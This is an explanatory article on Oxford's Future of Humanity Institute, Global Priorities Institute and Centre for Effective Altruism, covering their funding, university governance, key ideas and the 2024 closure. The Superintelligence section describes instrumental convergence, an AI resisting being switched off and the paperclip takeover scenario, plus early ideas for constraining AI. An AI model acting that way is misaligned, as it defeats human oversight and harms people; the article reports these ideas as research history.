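# Oxford's existential-risk institutes and the 2024 closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

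## Three Oxford institutes and what it means to set an agenda

Three neighbouring organisations in Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), supplied much of the vocabulary and many of the researchers for the field that studies threats to humanity's survival. From 2021 they shared an office building, Trajan House. The University of Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024, and GPI closed at the end of July 2025. According to *Trajan House current goals and updates*, a notice for prospective tenants, CEA has run the building since August 2025, and both CEA and Forethought, a research organisation, use it as a main base. Around fifty people from outside CEA work there, according to *Asher Benter*, CEA's profile of the building's manager.

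When an institute closes, the people who worked there lose an employer but may keep their influence over which questions others take seriously. That influence may have spread to many independent people, or much the same circle may still hold it through other organizations.

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with funding for three years, and it lasted nearly nineteen. Philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists worked there together, with no teaching duties, on what FHI described in its closing statement as "big-picture questions for human civilization". FHI was a research unit within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, not a separate company or charity, so its staff were university employees and its grants were university money.

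The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in 2018 and kept closer to ordinary academic work. Its philosophers, economics researchers and psychologists studied unresolved questions for people who want to do the most good, published in peer-reviewed journals and tried to interest other academics in the same problems. GPI reports on its closing page that it hosted 20 workshops and two series of memorial lectures over seven years. It too belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, and the University of Oxford's *Repairs and Maintenance* page lists it under that faculty in the entry for Trajan House.

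The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is not part of the university. It runs conferences and an online forum for the effective altruism movement and supports hundreds of local groups, according to its *EA Hub Office Manager* advertisement for a job at Trajan House. Its name causes some confusion because a charity now called Effective Ventures once had the same one. Open Charities' *Effective Ventures Foundation* entry, a copy of public register data, lists that charity's registration date as 20 November 2012. The charity became the legal home of several projects, including CEA and the careers advice service 80,000 Hours.

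### Existential risk, effective altruism and longtermism

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential for a good future. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would meet the second part of this definition even if everyone survived it. A war that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild.

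Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good, and acts on the answer. An early argument for it came from Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, who showed that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude. If the best programme does a hundred times as much good per pound as another, a donor who picks the second loses 99% of what the money could have achieved. Anders Sandberg, one of FHI's first researchers, writes in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that donors could easily incur a 99% loss.

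Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. "Strong" longtermism makes it the most important feature of our most important decisions. The usual argument for either is that a person's wellbeing matters equally whenever that person lives, and that the future could hold vastly more people than the present. Bostrom worked out one consequence in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*. If value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than settling the universe sooner. Each year of delay loses an enormous amount of wellbeing, but extinction would lose all the wellbeing the future could hold. If the universe's resources stay usable for a billion years, a year's delay loses roughly a billionth of the total, while cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point gains a hundredth, as much as ten million years of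 delay would lose.

People can accept some of these three ideas without accepting all of them. Someone who cares only about people now alive still has enough reason to fear extinction, and an effective altruist can give all their donations to global health. In Oxford the ideas overlapped heavily, partly because the same people worked on them. Ord helped found effective altruism, worked at FHI and later wrote *The Precipice*, a popular book on existential risk.

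### Why an institute with its own donors needs permission

Oxford is a federation whose 43 colleges and halls are legally independent, each with its own statutes, endowment and governing body (University of Oxford, *Organisational structure*). Faculties and departments belong to the central university, which groups them into four divisions. FHI and GPI were under the Philosophy faculty, which is in the Humanities Division. The divisions make day-to-day decisions about finance and planning (University of Oxford, *Governance and finance*). In Humanities, the chairs of the faculty boards sit on the divisional board, which agrees annual budget targets (University of Oxford, Humanities Division, *Governance*).

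It may seem odd that an institute whose donors cover its costs should have to ask anyone before spending. The difficulty is that FHI could not itself employ a researcher or take legal ownership of a grant. Only the university could, and it acts through its faculties. Under the hiring rules on the University of Oxford's *Academic Appointments* page, faculties in Humanities manage recruitment. They need the division's approval to create most posts, but not for research posts with external funding. This sounds like a freedom for institutes like FHI. In practice it probably makes the faculty the gate that counts, since no higher body has to look at the post at all. (These are the current rules; the ones in force in 2020 may have been different.)

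Grant applications also go through several people. The University of Oxford's *Research Support* page describes divisional staff who work with the applicant and the central Research Services office, and who advise the faculty's head of administration and the chair of its board. Researchers in one of Oxford's medical departments may need permission from a head of division or department before they apply, according to university guidance. A faculty can have ordinary reasons to hesitate over outside money, since somebody has to draw up the contracts, run the recruitment, report to the funder and prepare for audits, and a donor does not always pay for that person.

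Money for FHI got stuck at each stage. In 2018 the institute received £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Much of it stayed unspent, Sandberg writes, because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and from 2020 froze hiring altogether. In another case, after a funder and the university had both approved a small grant, FHI's administrators still had to read and write 308 emails before the money reached an account they could use. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, describes a COVID-19 forecasting project that was offered philanthropic money to expand. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. These stories come mostly from FHI's side,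 and the university answered Ough's detailed questions with a short general statement.

Ough reports that FHI's senior staff considered joining a college, transferring to the Faculty of Physics, and leaving the university altogether. The same structure explains these options, because each would have changed whose consent they needed.

CEA did not have this problem, because a charity answers to its trustees and can take an office beside a university institute without becoming part of the university. Open Philanthropy had to deal with both the university and CEA when it supported a shared office for CEA, FHI, GPI and the Forethought Foundation. It recommended two grants, totalling $776,271, to the university and to CEA. The separation also affected people inside Trajan House, where, Ough writes, university employees, including FHI's researchers, were not allowed to use the nap room.

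### Four ways to set an agenda

Setting an agenda means influencing which questions a field treats as important, how it frames them, and who is trained and paid to work on them. Sandberg describes "field-building" in similar terms, as convincing other practitioners that a topic deserves study, showing that progress is possible, writing research agendas, founding organisations and, if all goes well, helping to steer funding towards the field. For the Oxford groups, the work consists of coining concepts, ranking problems, training entrants and directing money.

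A new concept lets people who have never met work on the same problem. In 2011 Bostrom published a typology of "information hazards", harms that can come from spreading knowledge. In 2019 a group that included several FHI researchers applied the idea to biotechnology, where a finding that helps medicine can also help someone make a weapon. Credit for such concepts is harder to assign than FHI's admirers sometimes suggest. Sandberg lists existential risk and astronomical waste among the ideas that FHI invented, yet the institute's own bibliography marks Bostrom's 2002 and 2003 papers on those subjects as "pre-FHI". Sandberg also concedes that outside associates did most of the field-building on many topics, while FHI gave them a stable place to meet.

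Ranking tells people what to work on first. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used the fossil record to put an upper limit on the rate at which natural hazards would drive humans extinct. The limit was low, so they had a strong case that the larger risks are human-made. Anyone persuaded by this will probably study engineered pandemics before asteroids. FHI researchers often used very rough numbers for ranking, arguing that when one quantity is many orders of magnitude larger than another, even large errors don't change the order. That is fair, but in arguments like *Astronomical Waste* the huge numbers depend on the moral premise that possible future people count in full. Someone who rejects that premise can do the same arithmetic and get a different ranking.

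Training helps decide who will be doing the work in ten years. From 2018, FHI's Research Scholars Programme gave young researchers two years at the institute, and a scholarship scheme funded doctoral students across the university. GPI ran summer fellowships and a predoctoral programme in economics, and lists fourteen placements for its alumni, at Stanford, Chicago, MIT and elsewhere. CEA's local groups and the careers advice from 80,000 Hours reached people outside the two institutes. FHI was also selective about whom it kept. Sandberg estimated that it offered an extension to perhaps 30% of the people it hired.

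Money is the least straightforward of the four because influence runs both ways. Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge 10% of their earnings to charities they judge effective, so the ideas guide where the money goes. In FHI's early years, funding often shaped the research. Its researchers took on less relevant topics to pay the bills, and they studied risk models in insurance because the insurer Amlin was paying. Large unrestricted grants later let them follow their own priorities, but only after a funder had found those priorities appealing. People who never worked at Oxford therefore helped set its agenda.

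A charity can do all of this without a university, but Oxford added doctoral students, a research environment and a name that helped researchers gain access to people and institutions. Ough reports that FHI's staff valued the association so much that they were reluctant to leave even when relations with the faculty were bad.

### Dispersal and relocation

When an institute closes, its premises, people, legal control, money and choice of questions may each be either dispersed or relocated. Something is dispersed if it ends up with many organizations that decide independently of one another, and relocated if a small, connected group keeps it at a new address or under a new name.

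| | Dispersal would look like | Relocation would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Former occupants work in unrelated buildings and cities | Allied groups gather again under one roof, in Oxford or elsewhere |
| People | Former staff join employers with few ties to each other, and newcomers enter by many routes | Most former staff move to a handful of allied organisations, which also train the newcomers |
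| Legal control | Separate boards hire and sign contracts without needing each other's consent | A new entity takes over, with many of the same people in charge |
| Money | Several funders with different priorities pay for the work | The same one or two funders pay for most of the successors |
| Choice of questions | Researchers disagree about what matters and develop terms of their own | Successors work through the same list of problems in the same vocabulary |

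FHI's largest team, its programme on the governance of AI, had already left the university in 2021. It became a spin-out, a separate legal entity called the Centre for the Governance of AI. Oxford no longer had any legal control over the team, but its subject stayed the same.

The five also differ in what they can prove. A shared building is weak evidence of shared authority, since people can eat lunch together and agree on very little. Having separate legal boards doesn't show much independence if one grantmaker pays for all of them. The choice of questions bears most directly on agenda-setting but is the hardest to measure, because two groups may study the same problem out of loyalty to a common source or because the problem has become impossible to ignore. Some things may also have simply ended, rather than dispersed or relocated.

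People close to the events have already offered answers. The Future of Humanity Institute said in its closing statement that AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and academic centres now pursue topics that once survived on the margins of a single philosophy department. *Trajan House current goals and updates*, written by the building's manager, argues that Oxford still has the conditions behind the earlier research, such as intellectual freedom and a concentration of academics, and invites three to five more organisations to move in. Both sources have an interest in their accounts, since the institute was describing its own legacy and the manager was trying to fill offices.

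## 2005–2020: The Future of Humanity Institute and its questions

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future, gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in its history. The money created what is now the Oxford Martin School, a group of research institutes that included FHI. FHI began with a small share of the gift, enough to pay a few people for three years, according to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), a book about people who try to prevent global disasters. Sandberg puts the grant and its extensions at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than 2% of the gift.

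Bostrom was then a postdoctoral fellow in the philosophy faculty and had already come across Martin. Another young philosopher, Julian Savulescu, told Bostrom that Martin planned to fund research on the future, and Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. FHI's staff said that Bostrom sat beside Martin at a donors' dinner and won him over by talking about existential risk, but Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point. He no longer remembers which dinner happened when.

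He wanted people who could work on subjects with no agreed method. His first three hires included Anders Sandberg, a fellow Swede with a doctorate in computational neuroscience. Both men belonged to the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists, who hope to use technology to radically improve human bodies and lifespans. Toby Ord, who had moved from computer science to philosophy, was another early hire. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, arrived in 2011. Sandberg, Ord and Drexler all stayed until the institute closed.

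### A greenhouse for neglected topics

Sandberg compares FHI to a greenhouse. Its researchers looked for an important topic that almost nobody was studying, got at least one solid result and drew other people in. They moved on once the new field could continue without them.

Work on whole brain emulation moved largely outside FHI. The idea is to copy the structure of a nervous system into software in enough detail that the software works as the brain did. FHI held a two-day workshop in May 2007, and the following year Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap of the technology needed. Neuroscientists and microscope engineers elsewhere then did most of the practical work, and many of the original participants met again in Oxford in 2023 to take stock. FHI also gave up a line of research on automation. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had found a way to estimate which jobs machines could take over,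 and their figure of 47% became famous, though Sandberg says people often misunderstand it. They continued the research in a separate Oxford Martin programme.

Researchers were taking FHI's topics elsewhere long before the university closed it, and Sandberg counts this as success. The AI governance team is an exception, because it left in 2021 mainly to escape the faculty's restrictions.

Bostrom tried to protect his staff from ordinary academic duties. He compared the staff to jewels that needed a custom-made setting. They did no teaching and had very few planning meetings. Their contracts usually lasted two or three years, which let Bostrom take chances on unusual people because he could decline to renew them.

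At first he could not protect FHI's researchers from the pressure to publish. Between November 2005 and July 2007 FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg says the researchers felt they had to write things that other academics would recognise. The pressure eased as money with fewer conditions arrived. The Martin School, Amlin and private donors gave FHI a little over £4 million between 2005 and 2016. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was about three times that total.

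Some research came out as technical reports instead. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* page lists 26 of them from 2008 to 2024. According to the page, some papers were too brief, too technical or too far from mainstream interests for a journal, though a few appeared in journals later. Other FHI research may never have been published. In 2019, when the staff collected ideas about what might kill the institute, one person suggested that too much research was ending up in private Google documents. That suggestion got ten votes, and the most popular one got fifteen.

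### From human enhancement to catastrophic risk

In its early years FHI worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, such as using drugs or genetic selection to improve people's thinking. Its first big project, from 2006 to 2008, was a European Union study called ENHANCE. The best-known idea from this period is probably the "reversal test", which Bostrom and Ord published in 2006. Under this test, someone who thinks raising human intelligence would be bad should ask whether lowering it would be good. If both changes seem bad, that person needs a reason to think the present level is the best one. Otherwise the objection may just be a preference for what already exists.

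FHI wound this work down from about 2010. Catastrophic risks and AI looked more important by then, and Sandberg adds that the academic debate on enhancement had settled into fixed positions.

The work on catastrophes had started alongside it. In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays on threats including asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology. FHI held a conference on the subject that year, and AI was one of several topics.

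Much of FHI's own contribution concerned how to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The historical record is a poor guide because nobody would be left to study a catastrophe that killed everyone, so a species with a safe past may just have been lucky. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this bias the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper.

That year, Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand argued that for very small risks, the chance that the experts are wrong can matter more than the number they calculate. Suppose physicists calculate that a new particle accelerator has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the planet, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake. If the true danger in those cases is one in ten thousand, the overall risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the physicists' figure. They found that earlier safety studies of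 accelerators had somewhat neglected the chance of such mistakes.

### The astronomical-waste argument

The argument for prioritising extinction risk over almost everything else is older than the institute. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) starts from the energy that stars radiate into empty space. He argues that an advanced civilisation could use this energy to support people with good lives, so each year that passes before humanity settles the universe is a year without those lives.

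The paper's most striking number is at least about 10^46 potential lives lost for each century of delay, counting only our own supercluster of galaxies. Bostrom took this from Ćirković and did not rely on it, because it assumes that people could make good use of everything that now goes to waste. No known technology comes anywhere near that. His own estimate has three parts:

- The Virgo Supercluster contains about 10^13 stars.
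- A computer built around one star could perform about 10^42 operations per second.
- A human brain performs about 10^17 operations per second, or fewer.

Dividing the second figure by the third gives 10^25 simulated minds for each star, or 10^38 for the whole supercluster. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses about 10^38 lives. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom also makes the estimate with ten billion biological humans around each star, and the loss is still more than ten trillion lives per second of delay.

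Bostrom argues that safety matters more than speed, though he admits that his reasoning looks like a case for hurrying, because a delay loses so little of a very long future. If a settled universe would produce *r* worthwhile lives a year for *T* years, a delay of *d* years loses *r* × *d* lives, and one percentage point of extinction risk reduces the expected number of lives by 0.01 × *r* × *T*. The two losses are equal when *d* is 0.01 × *T*, so if the future would last a billion years, one percentage point of risk is as bad as a delay of ten million years.

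The number of lives cancels out of this comparison, so the choice between speed and safety is the same whether the right figure is 10^46, 10^38 or far smaller, as long as the future could be very long. The huge numbers matter when someone compares preventing extinction with a cause such as malaria, where the number of people helped is known and not unusually large.

The argument assumes that one person's welfare counts no less because many other people are also happy, and that future welfare counts as much as present welfare. Bostrom thinks both assumptions could be relaxed a little, but even a small discount on future welfare greatly weakens the argument. If we value each year 1% less than the one before, a one-year delay lowers the value of the whole future by about 1%, as does a one-percentage-point increase in extinction risk. Reducing the risk by one point would then justify a delay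 of about one year, rather than ten million. Most utilitarians reject this kind of discounting for moral goods, but people who accept it need not accept the conclusion.

Bostrom also considers the view that we have duties only to people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction in 2003 would have meant about 40 lost years of life for each of six billion people, which he considers terrible but in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. He adds that if there is even a 1% chance that some people now alive will survive to enjoy a settled universe, they have an enormous amount to lose. Preventing extinction is then no longer the only priority. There is a trade-off between safety and speed, because these people could die of old age before the universe is settled.

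Later writers usually use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction rather than from delay, according to the *Astronomical waste* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Ough uses the older sense when he suggests that the argument made FHI's staff impatient with university paperwork. But by Bostrom's own reckoning, a year's delay matters little, so paperwork would be a serious problem only if it held up work that reduces the risk of extinction.

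### *Superintelligence* and early AI safety research

In 2009 Bostrom started a book about existential risk, and the chapter on AI kept growing. He circulated an early draft at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011. In 2014 he published the chapter as its own book, *Superintelligence*, which became a New York Times bestseller.

Two ideas from Bostrom's earlier work support much of its case. The "orthogonality thesis" holds that intelligence does not determine goals, so an extremely capable system could have almost any goal. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that systems with very different goals would have reasons to do some of the same things, such as gathering resources and preventing anyone from switching them off. Bostrom's well-known illustration is an AI with the job of making paperclips, which improves itself and then turns the Earth, and later parts of space, into paperclip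 factories. It harms people because they are in the way, without hating them.

FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey in 2011 and 2012 to work on technical solutions. One approach was to restrict a system to answering questions. Armstrong also studied how to make a system indifferent to certain events, so that it would have no reason to cause or prevent them. Later researchers studied how machines could learn what people value, and how a person could step in while a machine learned by trial and error. Many AI researchers doubted that any of this was science, so FHI's staff began publishing at AI conferences.

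Ough points out that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback after both had spent time at FHI. In this method, people rate a model's answers and the ratings guide its training. Every major language model now depends on it. Their later work is better evidence that FHI attracted good people early than that it invented the technique.

Drexler, also at FHI, saw the danger differently from Bostrom. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), one of the technical reports, he argued that many tasks do not need a single agent with its own goals. He expected that companies would be more likely to build a large collection of specialised services, which could offer many of the same benefits with fewer of the risks.

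### The unilateralist's curse

As AI work grew, FHI set up a biosafety team. Its members took part in meetings on the Biological Weapons Convention and studied how investigators could trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it. David Manheim and FHI's Gregory Lewis compiled a list of cases between 1975 and 2016 in which people were exposed to dangerous pathogens through human error or intent.

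Biology also illustrates a more general problem. If ten laboratories make the same dangerous discovery and nine keep quiet, the tenth can still publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that groups in which any member can act alone will act too often, even if every member is unselfish and unbiased. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but had not. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

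In their model, several people each estimate the value of an action. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error, and anyone who gets a positive number goes ahead, so whether the action happens depends on the highest estimate, even if the average is accurate. If each person has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the probability that at least one of *N* people does it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone then makes the mistake about 16% of the time, a group of four about half the time, and a group of twenty about 97% of the time.

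"The Unilateralist's Curse" discusses several ways to correct for this. People can share what they know before anyone acts, though this is awkward if the information itself is dangerous. They can also be more cautious on their own, by asking what it would mean to be the only one who favours the action, since only then does their decision make a difference. In one version of the model, a group of four does best if its members act only when their estimates of the action's value exceed 1, not 0. A third approach, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought", is to hold a vote, or imagine one, and accept the result even while disagreeing with it.

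Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own argument. Many things we now call progress began with people who ignored their peers' opinions. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers showing how badly the Vietnam War was going, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that people used to be too obedient for other reasons, so a bias towards acting alone did some good. In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, a critic emphasizes the historical record and finds the mathematical model less useful.

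The mathematics is sound, but how much the curse matters depends on the case. If everyone works from the same evidence and makes the same mistakes, adding more people adds little danger. The curse also does no harm when the action is good. It is most worrying when the action cannot be undone and the people who could take it cannot easily talk to each other, as with publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus.

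### *The Precipice* and the institute's reach

Ord launched *The Precipice* on 6 March 2020, two weeks before Britain's first COVID-19 lockdown. Sandberg calls it the first full-length book on existential risk for a general audience. FHI's biosafety team had already told colleagues to prepare to work from home. FHI researchers then set up a forecasting website that reached 10,000 users a day, and Jan Brauner and others published a study in *Science* on which government measures had slowed the virus. Sandberg says the study has become one of the most cited papers in the journal's history.

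By then FHI was well known outside Oxford, partly because Elon Musk had praised *Superintelligence*. His money reached FHI indirectly. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million for research on safe AI, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge reported (CSER, 2015). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, ran the programme, and researchers anywhere could apply. Musk explained in the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* that leading AI researchers had said AI safety was important and that he agreed.

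That July the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced a £1 million grant from the programme to FHI and CSER jointly. Some of the programme's money came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended $1,186,000 for it. Sandberg says that FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from this first round. That was a large sum for a small institute, but it was one award from an open competition with more than one funder. When FHI closed, *The Guardian* called Bostrom an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher" in its headline.

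FHI also reached governments. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies, and at least eight FHI researchers were invited to speak to the British parliament. Ord contributed to the UN's *Human Development Report* for 2020. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord in his speech to the UN General Assembly. Sandberg and Ough both mention the quotation with some pride. It shows that Ord's book had reached the prime minister's office, but it is weak evidence that any policy changed.

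### Was the research good?

Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that FHI's work may have had an impact but that a good part was "of low quality and maybe even harmful" for understanding global risk. She mainly objects that FHI sorted dangers into separate categories such as AI, pandemics and climate change. She would rather study how institutions and incentives raise risk across the whole system.

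Ough illustrates this with factory farming, which makes diseases more likely to pass from animals to people. A few companies take the profits while everyone shares the danger. Someone who treats pandemics as a separate problem may design better masks and never ask why the outbreaks keep happening. FHI usually replied that looking for deeper causes is worthwhile but unlikely to bring quick results, especially for a small institute.

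That is a fair defence of how FHI spent its time, but it doesn't answer the charge that its categories were misleading. Nor do papers in good journals, since a careful paper can still divide up the subject badly. In Ough's book, though, Cremer speaks only in general terms and doesn't show which papers were poor. FHI's researchers also did some work of the kind she wanted, since the unilateralist's curse is closely related to the conflict between private decisions and shared risks.

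Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, considers the paperclip story outmoded because AI seems to be developing into many systems rather than one that breaks out and takes over. Drexler had made a similar point at FHI in 2019. Still, Baum thinks it would be "a little harsh" to call the forecast a mistake, since meaningful AI did not exist when FHI made it, and he allows that the technology could still turn in that direction. Even many separate systems could be dangerous, because each might pursue goals that nobody intended.

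Baum credits FHI for backing up its fame with years of serious research. He compares it favorably with Stephen Hawking, Jared Diamond and Steven Pinker, who in his view wrote about humanity's future without becoming experts on it.

Sam Altman, who went on to run OpenAI, called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Ough wonders whether people like Altman would have been less excited about the power of AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. When Ough asked whether FHI had been a success, Bostrom said it was too early to tell.

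## 2009–2022: The Centre for Effective Altruism and its programmes

Toby Ord, one of FHI's first researchers, had read the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that anyone willing to ruin a coat to save a child drowning in a pond should also be willing to give up the price of the coat to save a child far away. Ord looked for the most cost-effective charities, found that they worked on neglected diseases in poor countries, and pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. In 2009 he met Will MacAskill (then Will Crouch), a graduate student with similar ideas. Ough writes that they talked for five hours over coffee in a graveyard. MacAskill then helped Ord found Giving What We Can.

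Sixty-four people joined Giving What We Can in its first year. By the end of 2011 it had 177 members, mostly academics, in five chapters that included Cambridge, Princeton and Harvard, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Giving What We Can*. By 2022 it had more than 7,000. The organisation told members which charities did the most good with each pound, so they did not have to study health economics. In late 2011 it recommended two groups that worked in Africa, one on tropical diseases and one on deworming. The University of Oxford claimed some of the credit in *Giving What We Can*, a case study for the national assessment of research, which traced the organisation to Ord's early work in ethics.

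80,000 Hours applied the same reasoning to careers. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd launched it quietly in February 2011 as High Impact Careers. Its later name refers to roughly the number of hours in a working life. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd recalls that data from Ord eventually led to its founding. In those data, the best health treatments did about 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one. Todd adds that mistakes in the original analysis exaggerated the top result, but the best treatments still ranked highest after the correction.

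Todd bases his case for global health on a simple calculation. The poorest people in the world have about a twentieth of the income of poor people in rich countries. If a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income, it should do about 20 times as much good for the world's poorest. Choosing the best health programmes multiplies this by perhaps five, bringing it to 100 times. By this estimate, giving a tenth of a salary to such a programme does as much good as giving ten salaries to fight poverty at home.

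### One name, two organisations

By the summer of 2011, both projects wanted to pay staff, so they needed a charity and a name for it. The founders also wanted a better word for people like themselves, whom they had been calling "super-hardcore do-gooders". They considered words such as "rational", "optimal" and "effective", and in early December "Centre for Effective Altruism" clearly won a vote among seventeen people.

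In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill dates the term to this vote. Others had put the words together earlier, including the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used "effective altruist" in 2007 but thinks it might be too generous to say he coined the term. In March 2012, Jeff Kaufman's *A Name for a Movement?* listed it as one of eight names in use, alongside "smart giving" and "efficient charity". By February 2013, Kaufman thought the community had settled on it.

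The founders of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had expected it to be a legal entity with no public presence. Until 2016 it was a small umbrella organisation for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. It then absorbed Giving What We Can and began running many programmes of its own, so people used "CEA" both for the whole charity, which still included 80,000 Hours, and for a separate organisation within it. In 2022 the charity renamed itself Effective Ventures to end the confusion, and "CEA" has since referred to only one project.

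All the projects still had the same trustees. Under rules from early 2023, the trustees leave daily decisions to each project's director, according to the Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024–25. Open Charities shows that the whole charity's income rose from £18.7 million in the year to June 2021 to £140.6 million the year after, while its staff grew from 29 to 49. Those figures cover every project, so they are a poor measure of CEA's size.

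### From research to advice, courses and grants

Staff at CEA and 80,000 Hours had to make choices for people who would mostly never read the research behind them. The most explicit of these choices were in 80,000 Hours' ranking of world problems, a guide to where an extra person can do the most good.

The ranking combines three factors. Scale is how much good it would do to solve a given share of a problem. Neglectedness is how much an extra person or dollar adds to the effort already under way. 80,000 Hours came to measure solvability as the percentage of the problem that doubling resources would solve, which might be 10% or more for an easy problem and 1% for a hard one. Multiplying the three gives the good done by each extra dollar. The scores are logarithmic, so two more points mean ten times as much good, according to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*.

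Neglectedness can matter a great deal on such a scale. An extra $1 million enlarges a $10 million field by 10%, but a $10 billion field by only 0.01%. The smaller field therefore scores six points higher for neglectedness, regardless of how serious its problem is.

The formula leaves much to judgement, including which problems to score. 80,000 Hours says it tests its main positions on subject experts and on "generalist advisors who share our values", in a description quoted in the forum post *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*. Choosing advisers who share its values is reasonable for an organisation with a point of view, but they are unlikely to overturn that view.

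CEA's main conference, Effective Altruism Global (EA Global), grew out of an event run by Leverage Research, a California group that handed it over in 2015. CEA chose the speakers and decided whom to admit. CEA's *Mistakes we've made* acknowledges that in 2016 it tried too hard to fill a large venue, using fake deadlines and emails that seemed to come from people who had not approved them. Admission later became more selective. In 2022 CEA held three EA Global conferences and supported nine others run by local organisers, and total attendance was about four times the previous year's. The events also served as a job market. Charity Entrepreneurship, which mostly starts charities in global health and animal welfare, found 13 of its 64 best applicants through them.

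Anyone can post on the EA Forum, so CEA controls what readers see first more than what people write. Use of the forum nearly tripled in 2022. In a survey that year, 40% of respondents said they had applied for a job because of the forum, though CEA thinks the true share is about half that, since heavy users were more likely to answer. In early 2023, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, arguments about the movement itself filled the front page, and CEA moved them to a separate section. The number of downvotes had doubled, which gave CEA good reason to think the discussions had become worse, but the move also made criticism of the movement's institutions easier to miss.

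Introductory courses gave CEA more control because it chose the readings. They lasted about eight weeks and often ran through student groups. In *CEA's 2020 annual review* (2020), CEA counted 184 people on the summer courses and expected about 430 more by the end of the year. CEA's online version alone reached over 1,000 people in the year to November 2021 and about 2,500 in 2022.

CEA also paid people to organise local groups. It funded 20 groups in 2020, with new grants for New York, Cambridge, Harvard, Brown, Yale and MIT. In 2021 it limited the programme to places it had chosen in advance. Groups elsewhere could apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which belonged to the same charity.

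The groups and conferences were meant to produce more "highly-engaged EAs", according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA grew a lot in the past year* (2021). These were people who cared impartially about others, thought very carefully about how to help, and acted on their conclusions, usually through their careers. To decide whether someone qualified, CEA interviewed them or looked for other strong evidence, such as a job at a demanding organisation with close ties to the movement. By this standard, a student group could succeed by sending its members to work for organisations already in the network.

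Donors could also use EA Funds to choose a broad cause and leave the choice of grants to a manager. At first each fund had only one manager, and Nick Beckstead ran both the fund for the long-term future and the one for building the movement. Partly because of this, grants were slow to come out, and in October 2018 CEA appointed teams for most of the funds.

CEA often did less with these powers than it had planned. It budgeted $3.7 million for grants to individuals and local groups in 2019 but spent about $1 million. In 2017 it promised the groups an online platform, then cancelled it the next year while other organisers were still making plans that relied on it. At the start of 2019 it had 20 staff and around ten substantial projects. CEA now says that by taking on so much, it claimed work that others might have done better.

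### From global poverty to existential risk

Giving What We Can began as a society for fighting poverty. Its members originally promised to give to whichever organisations could best "help people in the developing world". *Should Giving What We Can change its pledge?*, a forum post, proposed replacing this with "improve the lives of others", so that donors to animal charities or extinction research could also join. The new wording appeared between late November 2014 and early January 2015. According to another forum post, *Giving What We Can*, it was very controversial because people worried that it would dilute the organisation's purpose.

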